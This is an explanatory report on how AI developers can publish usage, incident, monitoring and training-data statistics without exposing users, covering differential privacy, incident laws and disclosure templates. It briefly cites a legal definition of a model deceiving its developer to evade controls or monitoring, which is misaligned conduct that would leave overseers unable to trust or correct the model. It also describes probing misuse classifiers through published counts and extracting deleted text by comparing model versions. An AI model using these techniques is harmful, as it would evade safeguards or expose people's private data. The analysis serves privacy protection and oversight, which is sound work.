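1. A differentially private version of k-means finds the centre of each group. The system assigns every conversation to the nearest centre but doesn't publish the assignments.
2. The system adds noise to the size of each group and skips groups that seem too small.
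3. A model chooses up to five keywords for each of a sample of conversations in the group, from a fixed list of about 200. The system counts how often each keyword appears, adds noise to the counts and keeps the most common ones.

In the group that includes the Maltese judge, the model might choose "debt" and "loans" for 40 conversations each, and "judge" for only one. With ε = 4 for the third step, the noise in each count has a standard deviation of about 1.7, so "judge" has almost no chance of being among the most common keywords. The model can't choose "Malta" unless it is on the list.

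The list of words needs protection too, because a rare word could expose someone. Liu and colleagues tried building the list from public conversations, which uses none of the privacy budget. In their main tests, they built it from the private conversations, with ε = 1.

### How much quality is lost

Liu and colleagues ran Urania on a public dataset of chatbot conversations and compared its summaries with those from a simplified version of Clio. The table shows how many of the simplified Clio's topics Urania also found. The total ε includes 1 for the group sizes and 1 for the keyword list.

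| ε for group centres | ε for keywords | Total ε | Topics found |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | No limit | No limit | 91% |
| 10 | 5 | 17 | 72% |
| 8 | 4 | 14 | 46% |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 27% |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 8% |

These guarantees are weak by usual standards, and even at ε = 14 Urania captured only 46% of the topics. A different keyword list, built with help from a language model, raised that share to 59%.

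Most of the loss seems to come from the first step. As ε falls, the private version of k-means finds fewer usable centres, and some are far from any real conversation. The number of groups fell from about 3,700 at the weakest privacy setting to about 300 at the strongest.

Individual summaries also became vaguer. When a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, the simplified Clio put the conversation under "Russian Language Support and Communication", while Urania put it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". A language model judge still preferred Urania's summaries 62% to 70% of the time. Liu and colleagues suspect that the judge favored broad labels and that people would notice the missing detail. Both systems did poorly when a model scored their summaries, averaging below 1.4 out of five.

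Urania's own privacy test provides little evidence about how much it improves privacy over a simplified version of Clio. In half of 200 runs, the researchers placed one sensitive conversation among 99 others, then tried to detect it from the summaries. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection, the attack scored 0.58 against the simplified Clio and 0.53 against Urania. With so few runs, that difference could easily be due to chance.

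Annamalai and colleagues provide stronger evidence. They attacked a version of Urania whose keyword list consisted of the possible diseases, which made the attack as easy as possible. With ε = 25 and Claude models, the diseases the attacker named were correct 48% of the time, compared with 100% for Clio. At ε = 50, the figure rose to 65%. So even a guarantee that looks very weak in theory can make an attacker much less certain.

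Urania's guarantee covers only the published summaries. It doesn't limit who can see the conversations during processing, for which Google uses trusted hardware.

### Running Urania every quarter

Urania's privacy guarantee covers a single conversation in a single run. Liu and colleagues leave open how to protect whole users and data that keeps arriving. The total privacy loss over a quarterly series depends on which conversations each run uses. The table assumes 20 quarterly runs with ε = 14 each.

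| Conversations in each run | What the guarantee protects | Total ε after five years |
|---|---|---|
| New ones only | One conversation | 14 |
| New ones only, one per account | A person with one account, in every run | 280 |
| All conversations so far | A conversation from the first quarter | 280 |
| One per account, with each account in only one of the 20 runs | A person with one account | 14 |

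A total ε of 280 gives practically no privacy guarantee. To keep the total at 14 for someone who is in every run, the developer would have to use ε = 0.7 in each run. Urania already missed 92% of the topics at ε = 5, so summaries made at ε = 0.7 would probably be useless.

In the last design, the developer randomly assigns each account to one quarter and ignores it in the other 19. This keeps the total at 14, but each run can use only a twentieth of the accounts. A service with hundreds of millions of users could still report worldwide topics from that share, but probably not topics for small countries. The developer would also need to store each account's assigned quarter for five years.

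The summaries would be a poor way to track change over time. Anthropic warns that two runs of its tool on the same data produce different groups, so a topic can seem to grow just because the boundaries between groups moved. Anthropic recommends using fixed categories to measure how common something is, and free-text groups to understand what those categories contain.

A developer could therefore run Urania once to discover topics, then publish quarterly counts for a fixed list of them. Suppose the discovery run uses one conversation per account at ε = 14, and the developer then counts each account under one topic per quarter. If it adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 10 accounts to each topic's count, 20 quarters of counts would add 2.5 to ε, with δ at one in a million. The total ε would be 16.5, compared with 280 for running Urania every quarter.

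The drawback is that a use nobody had thought of in the first year would end up under "other". If that category grew, the developer could run Urania again to find out why, but this would add another 14 for anyone included in both runs.

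## Reporting rare incidents, small misuse categories and monitoring results

Noise with a standard deviation of 10 accounts hardly changes the count for a topic that thousands of people discuss, but some of the figures readers most want from a developer are tiny. Suppose a developer had three serious incidents in a quarter, each involving a different user, and it adds Laplace noise to the count and rounds the result to a whole number.

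| ε | Standard deviation of the noise | Chance of publishing exactly 3 | Chance of publishing 0 or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 39% | 4% |
| 0.1 | 14 | 5% | 39% |

With ε = 0.1, the developer is eight times as likely to publish zero or a negative number as the true count. A developer with no incidents would publish a count of 3 or more incidents 39% of the time.

A different kind of noise wouldn't solve this, because differential privacy hides whether any one record is in the data, and for a rare incident that is what the public wants to know. By group privacy, a guarantee of ε for one incident is a guarantee of 3ε for three. With ε = 0.1, no published figure can be more than e^0.3, or 1.35, times as likely after three incidents as after none. A reader who initially thinks three incidents and none are equally likely can therefore become at most 57% sure that the incidents happened.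 With ε = 1, the limit is 95% for three incidents but only 73% for a single one.

Large totals don't have this conflict. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 5,005 pieces of content reported to the US child-safety clearing house in the second half of 2025. Noise of 14 would change that count by 0.3%.

Some incidents don't involve users' privacy. For example, an exact count of thefts of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) exposes no user.

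### Other ways to publish a small number

The developer could publish counts for longer periods. Three incidents a quarter add up to 12 in a year and 60 in five years. Noise of 14 is larger than the yearly count but less than a quarter of the five-year count. Even without noise, it is harder to connect a yearly count of 12 to a particular person than a count of 1 for June. The drawback is that readers wait longer for the figures, and after five years the developer will probably have retired the models that caused the incidents.

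Broader categories give faster results but can hide important differences between incidents. If a developer merges three deaths with 40 minor malfunctions and reports 43 "safety incidents", readers can't tell that anyone died. Merging countries is usually better than merging severity levels, because accountability depends more on how bad an incident was than on where it happened.

The developer could also ask the people involved for consent. If all three agree, it can publish the exact number and describe what happened. If only two agree, publishing their cases alongside a total of three reveals that the third person refused. Consent is hardest to get in the worst cases, because the person may have died or the request itself may cause distress.

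### Ranges and delays for national security requests

Anthropic's reporting on government requests for user data is a practical example of ranges and delays, with exact small numbers and a wide range in the same document. For the second half of 2025, Anthropic reported two requests for the content of conversations, covering eight accounts, and provided data both times. It also reported 20 requests for other account information, covering 55 accounts.

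Anthropic's previous report, which covered the first half of 2025, listed zeros for both kinds of request. If court papers later show that one of the two content requests covered three accounts, readers can subtract three from the total of eight to find that the other covered five, provided that no account was in both.

US law lets companies publish the number of national security requests they receive as a range. Anthropic reports that it received 0–99 in 2024, targeting 0–99 accounts. It updates this figure once a year, with a one-year delay, so its report on the second half of 2025 has no figure for 2025. That report repeats the 2024 range from the previous report, so it reveals nothing new about these requests.

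Because the range starts at zero, readers can't tell whether the government sent any requests at all. They would learn a little more if the range changed:

| This year | Next year | What a reader can infer |
|---|---|---|
| 0–99 | 0–99 | The number changed by at most 99 in either direction |
| 0–99 | 100–199 | It rose by between 1 and 199 |
| 0–99 | 200–299 | It rose by between 101 and 299 |

A published range can tell someone who already knows most of the count much more than it tells other readers. If an official knew of 99 requests and the company published 100–199, the official would know that there was at least one more. Readers can also compare the ranges for requests and accounts in the same year. If 0–99 requests targeted 100–199 accounts, at least one request must have covered more than one account.

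Like rounding, reporting a range doesn't satisfy differential privacy for any finite ε. But only the government can send the requests being counted, so outsiders can't push the count into another range by opening accounts.

Delaying publication protects investigations, but it does much less to protect users. By the time a figure appears, an investigation may have ended, and its target can no longer use the information to escape. But if a user's conversation about suicide led to an incident, anyone who saved that user's posts from the time can still match them to the table a year later.

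A range as wide as 0–99 would be useless for reporting serious incidents, because it would cover both a developer that had none and a developer that had one every four days. Narrower bands such as 0, 1–4 and 5–9 would show whether any incidents had occurred. But an entry of "1–4" in a table for a small country would confirm that at least one person there was counted in that row.

### What incident laws require

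A developer can also give exact figures to a regulator and publish only a summary. The regulator can then check whether the summary is fair, although the public has to trust the regulator to do so. Most of the new incident laws follow this approach.

| Law | What the authority receives | What the public receives |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents, within 15 days of discovery | Anonymised yearly summary, first due 1 January 2027 |
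| New York's RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents, within 72 hours, from 1 January 2027 | Anonymised yearly summary, from 1 January 2028 |
| California's SB 243 | Yearly number of crisis referrals, from 1 July 2027 | Data from the reports, posted online |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents, within 15 days or less | Nothing required by the article |

#### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California enacted SB 53 on 29 September 2025, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Under the law, companies that train the largest AI models report incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. The text on Counsel Stack exempts these reports from California's public records law. The state's own listing, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions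 Code*, confirms the date of the first summary.

New York's governor signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment that replaced its text on 27 March 2026, as BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026) records. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* gives 1 January 2027 as the date it takes effect. The final text, in New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

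- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or theft of them, that leads to death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

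This definition leaves out nearly everything in a developer's misuse tables, so the yearly count may well be zero or one. Removing the company's name from a summary of one incident wouldn't hide much, because few companies train models this large and newspapers may already have reported the incident. Neither law's reporting section sets a minimum count for publication.

Both laws bar the summaries from including trade secrets or anything that would compromise cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They don't list user privacy separately, but they also exclude information that other laws prohibit the state from publishing.

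From 2028, readers will be able to compare the two states' summaries. If California counts four incidents and New York three, the difference might come from a model that doesn't operate in New York or from a report that one office hasn't reviewed yet. This uncertainty gives the people involved some protection.

#### SB 243 and the count of crisis referrals

California's SB 243, *Companion chatbots* (California Legislature, 2025), covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time. It requires operators to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service and to report how many times they did so in the previous calendar year. In April 2026, the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026) still listed July 2027 as the start of reporting, so the first reports should cover 2026.

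The reports can't include personal information about users, but the law requires them to include the number of referrals, which can itself be revealing. If an operator has 40 users and reports one referral, people who know those users may be able to guess who received it. The state office may have more freedom than the operator to round such a figure, because the law requires the office to post "data from a report" rather than the report itself.

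The number is also a poor measure of how many users are in distress, because one person can receive dozens of referrals, and an operator whose chatbot missed every crisis would report zero. An earlier version of the bill, described in a California Legislature analysis, would have required counts of how often operators detected suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot itself raised the subject. The second count would have better measured the product's failures.

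Recent tests of ChatGPT's teen mode show that a safeguard can fail to trigger when it is needed. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026), testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts, each linked to a parent's account. None of these conversations triggered an alert to the parent. According to *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, OpenAI replied that the tests didn't accurately reflect its safeguards because alerts can take hours to activate after accounts are linked. The testers answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough. In either case, a published count of alerts would have missed these conversations.

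#### The EU's rules on serious incidents

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where they happened. Providers generally have up to 15 days to report, but only 10 if someone has died, and two for a widespread infringement of EU law and some other serious cases. They can file an incomplete report first and finish it later.

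The original start date was 2 August 2026, but the EU has since postponed its rules on high-risk systems. The EU published the amendment on 24 July 2026, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the obligations now begin on 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas of use, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, so in practice incident reporting should start on those dates too.

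The amendment also directs some reports to the EU's AI Office, including those on high-risk systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. This could let one office see incidents across all member states.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists early warning and accountability among the aims of reporting. The Commission's announcement, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), adds public trust. Confidential reports can serve early warning well, but it is hard to see how they would build public trust unless someone publishes at least a yearly count.

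### Rates of distress among ChatGPT users

Monitoring results are usually reported as rates. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.07% of users active in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These groups overlap, so adding the percentages would overstate the total share of users affected.

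TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025) cites 800 million weekly users, so the 0.15% rate for suicidal planning comes to about 1.2 million people. A rate based on so many people poses almost no privacy risk. The main concern is whether it is accurate.

#### Why most flagged users may be false positives

When a behaviour is rare, even a very accurate classifier can flag more people wrongly than correctly. OpenAI compares this to testing for a rare disease. If 0.05% of 800 million users were planning suicide in a given week, a classifier that caught 90% of them would correctly flag 360,000 people. If it also wrongly flagged 0.1% of everyone else, that would add about 800,000 people. The total would be 1.16 million, or about 0.15% of users, and 69% of those flagged would be false positives.

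These error rates are invented, but they show that the flagged share can be 0.15% when the true share is 0.05%. The next table shows the flagged share if the developer changes the classifier, or if the number of real cases doubles.

| Change | Real cases caught | Others wrongly flagged | Share of users flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 0.10% | 0.145% |
| Fewer false positives | 90% | 0.05% | 0.095% |
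| More sensitive classifier | 95% | 0.20% | 0.247% |
| Twice as many real cases | 90% | 0.10% | 0.190% |

Switching to the more sensitive classifier raises the flagged share by 70% with no change in the users, while a doubling of real cases raises it by only 31%. A reader who sees the flagged share rise therefore can't tell whether more people are in crisis or the developer has changed its classifier.

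OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* that its classifier sometimes underestimated how serious a message was, and that the company was tuning its thresholds. It also warned that later measurements may not be directly comparable with its October 2025 rates.

#### How to measure a rate that changes

If the developer knows both error rates, it can correct the flagged share:

true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (share of real cases caught − false-positive rate)

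In the example, the corrected share is (0.145% − 0.1%) / (90% − 0.1%) = 0.05%. But the correction depends heavily on the false-positive rate. If that rate were 0.12%, the true share would be about 0.03%. To measure a false-positive rate of 0.1% to within 0.01 percentage points, reviewers would have to check about 380,000 people who aren't in crisis.

Checking a random sample of flagged users takes much less work. With a sample of 1,000, the developer can estimate the share who are real cases (31% here) to within about three percentage points. But this doesn't show how many cases the classifier missed, and reviewers have to read the conversations of 1,000 people who may be in crisis. Making a statistic more accurate can therefore reduce users' privacy even if the published number reveals nothing about them. Reviewers also won't always agree. OpenAI's clinicians agreed 71% to 77% of the time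 when they judged whether the model had responded well.

When a developer replaces a classifier, it should run the old and new versions on data from the same period and publish both rates. Readers can then see how much of a change in the reported rate comes from the new classifier. The developer should do this only for large totals, because with small counts readers could subtract one count from the other to isolate a borderline case.

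OpenAI's October 2026 figures on teenagers avoid false precision by giving only upper limits. Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) reports that teenagers use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day on average, and that less than 2% of them use it for more than three hours without a break. Such limits protect privacy very well but make trends hard to follow, because the share of teenagers with such long sessions could rise from 0.2% to 1.9% without changing the published figure.

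### When detailed figures help abusers

Frequent, detailed figures can also show abusers what a developer detects. Suppose a developer publishes weekly counts of accounts flagged for weapons requests in each country, and a small country normally has none. Someone wants to test four ways of disguising a request, so they open 15 accounts there:

| Disguise | Accounts that use it |
|---|---|
| A | 1 |
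| B | 2 |
| C | 4 |
| D | 8 |

If the next table shows 11 flagged accounts, the classifier must have caught A, B and D, because 1 + 2 + 8 is the only combination that gives 11. Disguise C got through. (This assumes that the classifier treats every account with the same disguise alike.)

An abuser whose account is banned learns from the ban that the developer has detected the misuse. Published misuse counts reveal the most to abusers when a developer flags accounts silently, for example to watch a group before acting against it, because the count may be the only sign that the developer has noticed.

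Privacy noise is little help here. At ε = 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 1.4, which is enough to hide one account but not the difference between 110 and 150. The abuser can create a difference that large by using ten times as many accounts for each disguise. The developer would do better to publish a worldwide total once a year. The abuser's accounts would then be lost among thousands of others, and the total would come out after the classifier had probably changed.

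This reason for coarsening applies even when a figure exposes nobody. It is easy to abuse, because a developer with a bad classifier would also want to hide the results. Anthropic removed some misuse descriptions from the data it gave outside researchers for similar reasons. When developers redact the safety documents they must publish, the RAISE Act sensibly requires them to describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and to keep the full version for five years.

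A developer could treat its misuse tables the same way, but list the possible reasons for blank cells once, below the table. It shouldn't print the reason in each cell, because readers who saw "Withheld because of small numbers" would know that the count isn't zero. It could keep a record of which reason applies to each cell for a regulator to inspect.

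## Reporting what models were trained on, version after version

Developers report on training data once per model rather than once a quarter, but they now release models so often that these summaries also form a series. The people at risk include both users and people mentioned on web pages in the data. Anthropic's terms have allowed it to train on Claude chats since September 2025 unless the user turns this off, according to Open Terms Archive's *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, and it may still process chats flagged for safety review after a user opts out. People mentioned on web pages may never have used a chatbot and so have no account setting to change. A small website can be as personal as an account if one person writes all of it.

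### What the laws ask for

Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose AI model has to tell the public, in summary form, what went into its training. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets the form:

| Source of data | What the provider must publish |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | Names and links for large ones, a general description of the rest |
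| Data licensed from rights holders | Whether there is any, and whether it is text, images, audio or video |
| Other private datasets | Names if publicly known, otherwise a general description |
| Websites the provider crawled | Crawler names, dates, types of site, and a list of the main domain names |
| User data | Whether the provider used any, and from which services |
| Synthetic data | Which AI models generated it |

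A public dataset is "large" if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its type. The domain list must cover the top 10% of domains by amount of content. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. Bertuzzi (2025) points out in *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* that the 10% could apply to each type of content separately or to everything together.

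Providers report the total amount of data only in broad bands. For text, these are under 1 billion tokens (the word fragments that models process), 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion.

If a provider trains a published model on additional data that changes the summary, it must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant. The new version must link to the old ones, which makes them easy to compare. Removing data doesn't by itself require an update, but the next one can include the change.

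California's AB 2013 applies to generative AI systems released since 2022, whether free or paid, according to the bill text from the California Legislature (2024). Developers had to publish documentation of their training data by 1 January 2026 and must do so again for each later release, according to AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)*. Jones Day's *California bill will require disclosures about data used in training AI models* (2025) lists 12 required disclosures, including the sources and owners of the data and the number of data points, which developers may give as a range. Developers must also state whether the data includes personal information, but a yes or no is enough.

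### Two summaries from OpenAI

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) came out more than seven months after the model. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) followed about a month later and is nearly identical. The table shows some of the main entries.

| | GPT-5.2 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Date of summary | 30 July 2026 | 2 September 2026 |
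| Text | More than 10 trillion tokens | More than 10 trillion tokens |
| Video | 10,000 to 1 million hours | More than 1 million hours |
| Period of crawling | About 2018 to August 2025 | About March 2013 to May 2026 |
| Source of user data | Products such as ChatGPT and Codex | Products such as ChatGPT and Codex |
| Websites crawled | Types of site only | Types of site only |
| OpenAI models that generated data | GPT-5, o-series, GPT-4 family | GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 |

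Comparing these summaries reveals nothing about any user or website, and little about the data. For example, the crawling period for the newer model starts about five years earlier, but a reader can't tell whether OpenAI added old pages or corrected a date.

Both summaries give categories such as "region-specific portals" where the template calls for domain names. The only dataset named in either is Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

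Some summaries give more detail. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) graded the first five summaries they could find and gave the highest marks to the one for Apertus, a family of open models from Switzerland. The summary for the Polish model Bielik mentions Wikipedia pages in Silesian and Kashubian. In languages with so few writers, one person's work can make up a noticeable share of the data, although those pages are already public.

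### Before and after a removal

Suppose a small developer crawls 2,000 websites and must name the top 5%, which is 100 sites. One of them is a blog by Sofia Borg, a teacher in Malta, about living with bipolar disorder. In March she takes the blog offline and privately asks the developer to stop using it. That month, a user named Luca asks the developer to remove his chats. The developer retrains the model without the blog or the chats and publishes a new summary. It also publishes exact totals, which the template doesn't require.

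| | First version | Second version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Websites crawled | 2,000 | 1,999 | 1 |
| Tokens from websites | 4,180,000,000 | 4,179,400,000 | 600,000 |
| Users who chatted in Maltese | 3,412 | 3,411 | 1 |
| Tokens in their chats | 8,214,300 | 7,902,100 | 312,200 |

The new list of 100 names leaves out Sofia's blog and includes the site that used to be 101st. From the list alone, readers might think that her blog had only slipped down the ranking, but the totals show that one site and its 600,000 tokens were removed. Anyone who knows that Luca opted out also learns that he had written hundreds of pages to the chatbot in Maltese.

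Fairly modest rounding prevents readers from detecting a removal by subtracting one version's numbers from the other's. When rounded to one significant figure, the totals in both versions are 4 billion tokens from websites, 3,000 users and 8 million tokens from those users' chats. A removal can still show if a total is close to a rounding boundary, but the template's bands make this extremely unlikely for a large model. A yes-or-no answer about user data reveals a removal only if it leaves no users in the data.

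The developer could also cap each user's contribution at 100,000 tokens and add Laplace noise to the total for Maltese chats. With ε = 1, the noise would have a standard deviation of about 141,000 tokens, or roughly 2% of the total.

Names are harder to protect because, as with free-text labels, a developer can't add noise to them. Removing a personal blog points to its owner, while removing a site with thousands of authors reveals almost nothing about any one of them. A developer can therefore safely name large newspapers and forums, but should group personal sites under a category such as "personal blogs". That may conflict with the template, whose 10% rule makes no exception for personal sites. If a large developer's crawler used 30 million domains, the list would include 3 million of them, probably with many personal sites.

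Some removals are already public, because a website can use robots.txt, a file anyone can read, to tell crawlers to stay away. The summary reveals something new when the site's owner made the request privately or the developer removed the site for legal reasons.

For domains that aren't on the list, the European Commission recommends that providers tell rights holders on request whether they used a site. Answering these requests could replace publishing the names of personal sites, as long as providers check that the person asking controls the site. Otherwise, someone could ask about the same sites after every update and find out which ones were no longer used.

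### The model is also a release

Coarse summaries don't hide Sofia's blog if people can still find traces of it by comparing the models. Training on a sentence usually makes a language model more likely to produce it. Someone who can see the probabilities from both models can look for sentences that became less likely after the removal. The numbers here are invented:

| Next word | Model trained with the blog | Model trained without it | Difference |
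|---|---|---|---|
| Sofia **Borg** | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| Sofia Borg **has** | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Sofia Borg has **bipolar** | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.45 |
| Sofia Borg has bipolar **disorder** | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.02 |

The differences add up to 0.87, while the total for an ordinary sentence would be close to zero. The last word adds little because "disorder" often follows "bipolar", and both models predict it. The attacker can use a program to build the sentence word by word, keeping the candidates with the largest differences, so they don't have to guess the whole sentence in advance.

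Santiago Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues introduced this measure in 2020 as the differential score. They compared language models before and after updates and recovered specific phrases from the added text. Their models were tiny by current standards.

In 2021, Min Chen and colleagues tested whether an attacker who already has a particular record can tell if the developer deleted it from the training data. The attacker gives the record to the original model and the updated one, and a classifier trained on similar pairs of models judges whether the difference in their answers suggests a deletion. This often worked better than attacking the original model alone, so a deletion request could expose the person who made it. The tested models sorted images or rows of data into categories, and the attack was much less effective when they gave only the chosen category, without probabilities.

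For simple models, the attacker may be able to recover the deleted record itself. Martin Bertran and colleagues showed this in 2024 for linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of a person's characteristics. Deleting one person changes the weights by an amount that depends on that person's characteristics and on how the characteristics vary together across the dataset. An attacker who can estimate how they vary together from similar public data can work backwards to a close copy of the deleted record.

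Later work extended such attacks to large language models. Xiaoyu Wu and colleagues (2025) examined models retrained from scratch without the deleted text, which is usually considered the safest form of deletion. They used the differences between the old and retrained models' predictions to steer the generated text towards what only the old model had learned. In some tests, this doubled the success rate of extracting deleted text.

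These results matter most for developers that release small updates in which little besides the data changes, especially if people can download both models. GPT-5.2 and GPT-6 Astra differ in far more than one person's data, so the effect of one blog would be very hard to isolate. Attacks on a single large model are also fairly weak. In 2025, Jamie Hayes and colleagues tested strong attacks on language models with up to a billion parameters. In realistic conditions, the attacks scored below 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection. But this score is an average over many texts, and a model may memorize an unusual or often-repeated text much better.

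A developer can make these comparisons harder by combining many removals with a large amount of new data in one update. Withdrawing the old model helps only if nobody has saved a copy.

The way to get a formal guarantee is to train the model itself with differential privacy. Google trained the one-billion-parameter VaultGemma this way in 2025. Its guarantee has ε = 2 and a δ of about one in ten billion, but Google judged the model about as capable as ordinary models from five years earlier. The guarantee also protects only one stretch of 1,024 tokens. Sofia's blog fills about 586 of these stretches, so by group privacy its ε would be about 1,170, which guarantees nothing.

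Ordinary training provides no differential privacy guarantee at any finite ε. If a developer adds noise to the number of Maltese chats in a published table but also releases an ordinary model trained on those chats, the noise limits the privacy loss from the table, but the total loss from the table and the model has no proven limit.

### What a tokenizer reveals about the mixture

A tokenizer is the program that splits text into tokens for the model. Many developers build one by starting with single characters or bytes and repeatedly merging the most common adjacent pair. The order of the merges therefore contains information about the text used to build the tokenizer.

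Suppose that text was a mixture of English and computer code. In every 1,000 characters, the pair "th" appears 30 times in English and 5 times in code, while a double space appears twice in English and 40 times in code. If the tokenizer merged the double space before "th", the double space must have been at least as common in the mixture. With p as the share of code:

2(1 − p) + 40p ≥ 30(1 − p) + 5p

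This gives p ≥ 28/63, so at least 44% of the mixture was code. Each further merge adds another condition, and a real tokenizer has tens of thousands of merges.

Jonathan Hayase and colleagues used this method in 2024 to estimate the mix of data used to train several commercial tokenizers. They estimated that 39% of the data for GPT-4o's tokenizer was non-English and that about 60% of the data for GPT-3.5's was code. A developer may train the model on a different mix, so these figures don't necessarily describe the model's training data.

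The EU template doesn't require providers to disclose the exact mixture of their training data, because the Commission wants to protect trade secrets. Publishing a tokenizer can reveal part of that mixture. Publishing the worldwide share of code or non-English text doesn't expose any user.

### How much more should developers publish?

Rights holders mainly demand the names of websites. A publisher can't tell from the description "community and general-interest sites" whether OpenAI used its articles. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that no provider had named the specific sites it crawled. The lab, based at Trinity College Dublin, also found that most providers named Common Crawl without giving the version. Without the version, researchers can't look up which pages a provider could have used.

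More detail about training data can also help people protect their privacy. Someone whose name appears on a small forum can't easily ask a developer to remove that data without knowing whether the developer trained on the forum.

Critics also want more precise sizes. The campaign group Open Future (2024) proposed a weighted list of the top 5% or 100,000 domains, and its *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticises the Commission for settling on broad ranges. Maynard notes on a personal blog that Grok 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and an open model with only three billion parameters all fall in the same band for text. Stanford CRFM asks for data size to one significant figure in its *OpenAI Transparency Report*, part of a scoring project. That would tell researchers far more and still hide one person's contribution in nearly every case.

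Developers argue that their choice of data gives them a competitive advantage. A rival could copy parts of a weighted list, and someone who wanted to plant text in future training data could see which sites to target. These objections are much weaker for an unweighted list of large sites.

xAI has challenged AB 2013 in court, arguing that it is too vague and threatens trade secrets. *California Assembly Bill 2013 (2024)*, an online reference article on the law, cites legal commentators who think OpenAI's and Anthropic's compliance weakens the trade-secret argument. But the two companies' compliance shows only that a company can publish a general summary without giving away its secrets, not that a detailed one would be harmless.

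The argument has continued even as more summaries have been published. In early December 2026, the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries and 46 models that still seemed to need one. It gave GPT-6 Astra a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Zhang, Meinhardt and colleagues, 2026) argues that data disclosure rules often fall short of their aims. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the EU's AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that these requests also covered copyright.

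Most of the information that rights holders and researchers want poses little risk to privacy. The name of a newspaper's website, the version of Common Crawl and a rounded total of text tokens don't expose any user. A developer that withholds such details to protect a trade secret should give that as the reason. Privacy is a good reason to withhold the name of Sofia's blog or an exact count of Maltese users, even if neither has any commercial value.

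## How outsiders can check the figures and the privacy claims

A developer that publishes a noisy count claims to have counted correctly and to have added the noise it promised. Readers can't confirm either claim from the published number alone. A published 204 could be a true 202 with noise of +2, an exact 204 with no noise, or a true 230 that the developer deliberately understated. A method that verifies one claim may not verify the other.

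### How noise can hide a false figure

Biswas and Cormode (2022) point out in *Verifiable Differential Privacy* that a dishonest publisher can blame any discrepancy in its figures on the noise added to protect privacy, since revealing that noise would defeat its purpose.

A publisher can much less plausibly blame a false figure on noise if it announces in advance which distribution the noise comes from. The announcement does not weaken privacy, because the guarantee already assumes that readers know the distribution. Suppose a developer publishes 190 flagged accounts and a regulator later finds that there were 202. With Laplace noise at ε = 0.5, an error of −12 or lower happens about once in 800 releases. If the developer had announced only that it "adds noise", it could claim to have used ε = 0.05, in which case such an error would happen 27% of the time.

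Small lies are harder to catch in a single report, but they add up over many reports. If the developer subtracts 3 from each of 20 quarterly counts, no single quarter would look odd, because noise alone lowers a count by 3 or more 11% of the time. But the subtractions would lower the five-year total by 60, and the noise in that total has a standard deviation of only 12.6. Anyone who later obtained the exact total would have good reason to suspect cheating.

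The developer could also draw the noise ten times and publish the lowest result. Every draw would come from the right distribution, but the published count would typically be about 4 too low. This would also weaken privacy, because the figure would depend on ten noisy counts. In the worst case, ε would rise from 0.5 to 5.

### Auditors who see the records

An auditor with access to the raw data can check both the figures and the privacy claims. They can recount the flagged accounts from the logs, read a sample of the conversations and inspect the program that adds the noise. They can also run that program 10,000 times on invented data to measure the standard deviation of the noise to within about 2%, which is precise enough to detect a program that adds half the promised amount.

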